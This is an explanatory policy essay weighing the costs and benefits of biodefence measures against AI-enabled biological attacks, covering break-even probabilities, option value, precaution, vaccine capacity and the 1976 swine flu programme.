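But a programme that is worth its cost will usually look like a waste of money. If the true probability of a catastrophe were 0.5 per cent a year, comfortably above break-even, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of going twenty years without one. Critics could then complain that the programme had spent $200 billion for nothing, even though the decision was right given what people knew at the time.

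The break-even probability is sensitive to every number in the example.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.33% |
| The programme costs $20 billion a year | 0.67% |
| It prevents 10% of the loss | 1% |
| It prevents 60% of the loss | 0.17% |
| The loss is $1 trillion | 3.3% |
| The loss is $50 trillion | 0.07% |
| It costs $20 billion and prevents 10% of a $1 trillion loss | 20% |

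The programme in the last row would pay for itself only if a catastrophe happened every five years. So even when the possible losses are large, an expensive measure that barely works can cost more than it saves.

Lead times raise the break-even probability slightly. If a government pays for a programme for 20 years but needs the first four to build it, it gets only 16 years of protection, and the break-even probability in the first example rises from 0.33 to 0.42 per cent. The rule also compares the programme only with doing nothing, so a programme can pass and still be a worse use of $10 billion than, say, treating malaria.

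### Why the probability is the least known number

Officials can estimate a programme's cost from budgets and contracts. They can use COVID-19 as a guide to the losses an attack could cause. The International Monetary Fund put the pandemic's shortfall in economic output alone at $13.8 trillion by 2024. It is harder to estimate how much loss a defence would prevent, but trials and past outbreaks provide some evidence. Officials have no comparable record for estimating the probability of an AI-enabled attack.

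Studies of uplift, the added help that AI gives an attacker, cannot establish how likely an attack is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, too small to be statistically significant. A RAND exercise also found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. Yet the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. These studies used different models and methods, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such results directly. Even a precise measure of uplift would not show how many people want to carry out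 an attack.

Disagreement about a single input can determine whether a programme is worth funding. Olvera asked two experts how many people in the United States could misuse viral genomes, and their answers differed by a factor of roughly 150. If the chance of an attack were proportional to that number, and the higher estimate implied 2 per cent a year, the lower one would imply about 0.01 per cent. The example programme would be an excellent investment under the higher estimate but a poor one under the lower.

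Nobody can measure the danger, but analysts can work out the break-even probability and then ask whether the real one could plausibly be higher. People who disagree about the exact risk may still agree that it is above 0.03 per cent a year, or below 20 per cent. Leaving the danger out of the calculation would be less useful, because that would amount to setting its probability at zero, which few experts believe.

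The relevant probability also depends on the measure. A filter on a chatbot can only prevent attacks in which someone uses that chatbot, so its value depends on the risk that AI adds. A vaccine factory helps in any pandemic for which its vaccines work, including a natural one.

### The value of waiting for better information

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why it can be better to wait before taking a step that nobody can undo. If a government floods a valley to build a dam, it can't act on later evidence that the valley was worth more than the electricity. Leaving the valley alone for now keeps both choices open. That flexibility has value in itself, which economists call option value.

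Sceptics can use the same reasoning against spending early on biodefence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vaccine programme costs $60 billion, none of it recoverable, and would prevent $400 billion in losses if the danger is real, which has a 20 per cent chance. Starting now has an expected value of 0.2 × 400 − 60, or $20 billion. If a study could establish within two years whether the danger is real, a government that waited would spend the money only if it was. The expected value of waiting would be 0.2 × (400 − 60), or $68 billion, provided that the delay did no harm.

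If the danger is real, though, the delay will probably do harm, because the vaccines will be ready two years later. In this example, waiting is still the better choice if the late programme would prevent more than $160 billion in losses. So if the study gives a clear answer, a government can lose more than half of the benefit and still be right to wait.

That condition is hard to meet. The Active Site trial was slow and did not settle how much AI helps novices. A government that waited for a similar result would delay its decision and still have to make it without knowing whether the danger was real. Option value is a good reason to wait only when the government is waiting for a quick, informative test.

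Early action and delay can also both cause irreversible losses. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. It distinguishes the loss of flexibility that concerns economists from harm that is different in kind from ordinary losses. By either definition, a pandemic is worse than a wasted budget. A government can recover some of the money it spent on an unnecessary factory by renting it to a company that makes other vaccines, but it can't bring back people who died because it didn't build a necessary one, or recall an open-weight model.

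Sunstein's earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), argues that when regulators face an irreversible harm and don't know its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later instead of committing everything at once. In biodefence, the preparations for the 100 Days Mission, such as prototype vaccines and factories kept ready for production, are options of this kind. Each costs much less than a full response and shortens the lead time if the danger turns out to be real. The tools for slowing AI that company employees asked for in July 2026 would be another such option.

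### The precautionary principle

People who favour early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, whose versions vary widely in strength. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under this version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. An early measure still has to be worth its cost.

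About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Anthropic and OpenAI followed similar reasoning in 2025, when they added safeguards to models because they couldn't show that the models were safe without them.

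Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because precautions create risks too. Taken literally, the principle would forbid a company to release a model that might help a terrorist. It would also forbid the company to withhold the model, since patients might die waiting for a drug it could have helped discover. The principle seems to give an answer only if people overlook one of these dangers.

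He replaces it with a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which governments should take special precautions against the worst case. One reason is that people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. The other is the difference between risk, where someone can estimate the probabilities, and uncertainty, where nobody can. Under uncertainty, a government might choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome, which economists call maximin. An engineered pandemic with no defences is about as bad as outcomes get, so maximin would favour preparing for it.

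Applied without limits, though, maximin would lead to the same decision whether preparation cost $1 billion or $10 trillion. It is most reasonable when the precaution is affordable and its own worst case is tolerable. A stockpile of respirators easily meets both conditions, because the worst result is wasted money. Halting AI development is much harder to justify this way, because the worst case could include years of delayed medical research or a less careful rival taking the lead.

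### What advance vaccine capacity would return

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates in detail the value of preparing early for pandemics, although it concerns natural outbreaks and includes no risk from AI. It uses a record of 476 epidemics since 1600 to estimate how often an epidemic is severe, and the last 20 years of that record to estimate how often epidemics occur now. On these figures, the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 is about 1 per cent a year.

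They then added up deaths, lost economic output and lost schooling, valuing each life at $1.3 million, a worldwide average. The expected loss from future pandemics came to $712 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of it from deaths.

The proposed programme would spend $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards to add enough capacity to make 24 billion courses of vaccine a year. It needs this much because much of the capacity would turn out to suit the wrong vaccine. With it, the world could vaccinate 70 per cent of its population within six months of starting production, about seven months sooner than without it. The comparison assumes that, without the programme, factories would be built as fast as possible once a pandemic had begun, as governments and companies did for COVID-19. The table gives the expected costs and benefits up to the end of the next major pandemic, in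 today's value.

| | Invest in advance | Wait for the pandemic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, after renting out spare capacity | $50 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |
| Losses prevented | $785 billion | $246 billion | $539 billion |
| Net benefit | $735 billion | $231 billion | $504 billion |

The extra $539 billion is about 6 per cent of the $8.4 trillion expected loss from that pandemic. A defence can therefore be a very good investment even if it prevents only a small share of the harm.

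Several of the assumptions are cautious. Glennerster and colleagues allow a one-in-five chance that no vaccine works, and assume that only 30 per cent of the capacity could start making a successful vaccine immediately. They also assume that vaccination could prevent at most half of the harm, since treatments might prevent some of it and some people would refuse the vaccine. If pandemics were half as frequent, the gain would still be $293 billion. If every dollar of public spending cost society $1.30, because taxes discourage useful activity, the gain would be $494 billion. Waiting becomes the better choice only if pandemics are about 20 times rarer than estimated, so that one as severe as COVID-19 occurs about once in 2,000 years.

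The estimate is less reliable for the most extreme pandemics. Glennerster and colleagues assume that no pandemic will be deadlier than the highest published estimate for the 1918 influenza. Without that limit, the estimated gain rises to about $1.26 trillion, so much of the total depends on events that nobody has observed. The programme would also have to stay in working order for decades. During COVID-19, a company that the US government had paid to keep vaccine capacity in reserve failed to deliver because of contamination.

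The programme is worth funding even if AI adds no risk, because investing in advance would still yield a gain of $504 billion. If engineered attacks doubled the frequency of pandemics, the gain would rise by only about half, to $749 billion.

A government also does not have to wait for others to join. The United States alone would gain an estimated $61 billion, or $183 per person, from a programme in proportion to its size. But companies are unlikely to build vaccine capacity without public money. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, while early in 2021 the capacity to make one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society. Glennerster, Che and colleagues likewise find in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that manufacturers often have too little incentive to expand or work faster.

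### Who pays for precautions

Governments have balked at spending much less than $60 billion. The US health department cancelled a Moderna contract in 2025, and the National Institutes of Health closed its antiviral centres. Together these were worth about $1.3 billion, or 2 per cent of the programme's initial cost.

DNA suppliers pay for screening, but there are few good public figures on what it costs them. Much of the expense probably comes from false alarms, because software can check a sequence cheaply but a specialist has to investigate each match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review costs $200 and the software flags one order in 200. Reviews would then add an average of $1 to each order. If a rule covering shorter fragments raised the rate to one in 20, the average would rise to $10. That would matter little for a gene that costs hundreds of dollars, but a lot for a short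 fragment that costs less than $10. Better software could therefore save suppliers more than a weaker rule would, and a shared public service for reviewing matches would help small companies most.

Scientists lose time when safeguards block their work. Since attackers are rare, even an accurate filter mostly stops innocent people. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology questions come from attackers, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. If each mistake delayed a scientist by ten minutes, the total would be about 1,700 hours. That delay would be easy to justify if the filter prevented a pandemic, but hard to justify if the attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

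Restricting a company's model may slow down scientists who follow the rules while determined attackers switch to open tools. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The assessment found no link between how open a tool was and how useful it could be for misuse. Chan and colleagues want safeguards to focus on abilities linked to large-scale harm, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and leave other research alone.

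Patients would suffer if developers held back AI in general. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models trained on proteins to predict how the virus would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Nobody knows how many lives more capable models would save, but a rough calculation shows how much a pause would have to reduce pandemic risk to make up for the delay. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would eventually prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, a pause that delayed this by a year would lead to 600,000 more deaths. To save as many lives, the pause would have to cut the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by 6 percentage points, or of one that kills 100 million by 0.6 points.

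Holding back only the most dangerous biological capabilities would lead to far fewer deaths than a general pause. If it delayed a fiftieth of the medical benefit, 12,000 more people would die, and cutting the chance of the smaller pandemic by 0.12 percentage points would prevent that many deaths on average. A general pause may also lead to fewer deaths than in the example, because clinical trials often hold up a new drug for longer than research does.

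### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In 1976, the United States acted early and on a large scale against a pandemic that never came. That February, the Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that a virus from recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, was similar to the one that caused the 1918 influenza. Blood tests showed that it had spread from person to person, infecting more than 200 recruits. People under 50 had no antibodies to it.

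*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains why officials felt they had to decide within weeks. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the year's ordinary vaccine and were about to slaughter the roosters, as they did every year, after which production could not restart for several months. A memo to the health secretary argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford accepted the CDC's proposal to offer everyone a swine flu vaccine, budgeted at $137 million.

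The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. There appeared to be more cases than normal, and later estimates put the excess at about one per 100,000 people vaccinated. By December there was still no sign of the virus spreading, and officials stopped the programme on the 16th. A new health secretary then dismissed Sencer as head of the CDC.

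Sencer and Millar still defend erring towards overreaction when lives are at stake, though they accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate. Sencer had an obvious interest in defending the programme, but a rough calculation gives him some support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that side effects killed 30 people, that a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans and that vaccination would have saved a third of them. Vaccinating everyone would then, on average, have saved more people than it killed if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly one in 1,000.

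One of the government's vaccine advisers proposed a third choice, which was to make the vaccine and stockpile it. This would have kept the option of a fast response without exposing anyone to side effects. The danger was that the virus might spread faster than health workers could vaccinate people. If vaccinating in advance would have saved 3,000 more lives in a pandemic than releasing a stockpile at the first sign of spread, the chance of a pandemic would have had to be above 1 per cent to justify it, ten times the previous threshold. As the months passed without new cases, a chance that high became harder to believe.

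Congress's audit office later recommended that officials who act on very limited data set points at which to formally reconsider the programme. Ford had turned a health programme into a presidential initiative, which, according to Sencer and Millar, made people suspect political motives and made the programme harder to change or stop.

Legal preparation would have helped too. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people harmed by recommended vaccines. An official returned the proposal with the note "This is not a problem". Later that year the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits, and the public took this as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

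The false alarm may have done its greatest harm to public trust. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting backlash against flu vaccination. Loss of trust makes later defences less effective. If refusals reduce the share of losses the next vaccine prevents from 30 to 20 per cent, the break-even probability in the first example rises from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent.

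Most preparations for AI-enabled attacks carry less risk of hurting people. Cleaning the air, stocking respirators and keeping factory space empty can waste money, but they don't require healthy people to take a medicine against a disease that isn't spreading. A government can reasonably build these defences on weak evidence and demand stronger evidence before it uses defences that could hurt people.

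### What pays even if AI adds no risk

Many defences would be worth having even if AI had never existed. The following ranking, from best to worst, is a judgement about how worthwhile each measure would be if AI added nothing to the danger.

| Measure | Benefit without any AI risk | Cost if no attack comes |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air | Fewer ordinary infections every year, and slower pandemics | Equipment, electricity and maintenance |
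| Vaccine capacity and prototypes | Faster vaccination in natural pandemics | Part of the investment, since factories can make other vaccines |
| Reusable respirators | Protection for essential workers in natural pandemics | A stockpile that nobody uses |
| Outbreak detection | Earlier warning of natural outbreaks | Laboratories, staff and sequencing |
| Broad-spectrum antivirals | Treatment before a vaccine is ready | Research on drugs that may fail |
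| Chemical antidotes and plant security | Protection against accidents and older weapons | Replacing expired stock, and guarding sites |
| DNA synthesis screening | Fewer chances for skilled people to misuse synthetic DNA without AI | Checks and delayed orders |
| Filters and identity checks on AI models | Almost none | Blocked research and extra computing |
| A general slowdown of AI | None in biology | Delayed medicine and other lost benefits |

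Improving indoor air ranks first because people benefit from it even in years without a pandemic. Antivirals rank below vaccines because the research takes longer and nobody knows which drugs will work.

For respirators, the break-even rule is easier to apply in reverse, by calculating what share of the expected loss they would have to prevent. Suppose 10 million reusable respirators with spare filters cost $50 each and last ten years, which comes to $50 million a year. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic, the expected loss is $100 billion a year. The respirators would pay for themselves if they prevented 0.05 per cent of that loss.

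The measures at the top are also the easiest for people with different views of AI to agree on. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense plans its whole programme around biological threats from any source. But if natural pandemics already justify these defences and governments still haven't funded them, better evidence about AI may not persuade governments either.

A measure that ranks low in the table may still be worthwhile, because AI probably does add some risk. Suppose filters and identity checks cost the industry $500 million a year and would stop one in five AI-assisted attacks, each of which would otherwise cause a $10 trillion loss. They would pay for themselves if the yearly chance of such an attack was above one in 4,000.

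Justifying a general slowdown takes far stronger evidence. If it cost the world $1 trillion a year in lost benefits and prevented 30 per cent of the same loss, the yearly chance of an attack would have to be above 33 per cent for the benefits to exceed the cost. Few people who worry about AI and biological weapons would put the chance that high. A slowdown could also reduce other dangers, such as people losing control of AI systems. Supporters can fairly count those benefits too, but their case would then depend mainly on risks other than biological weapons.
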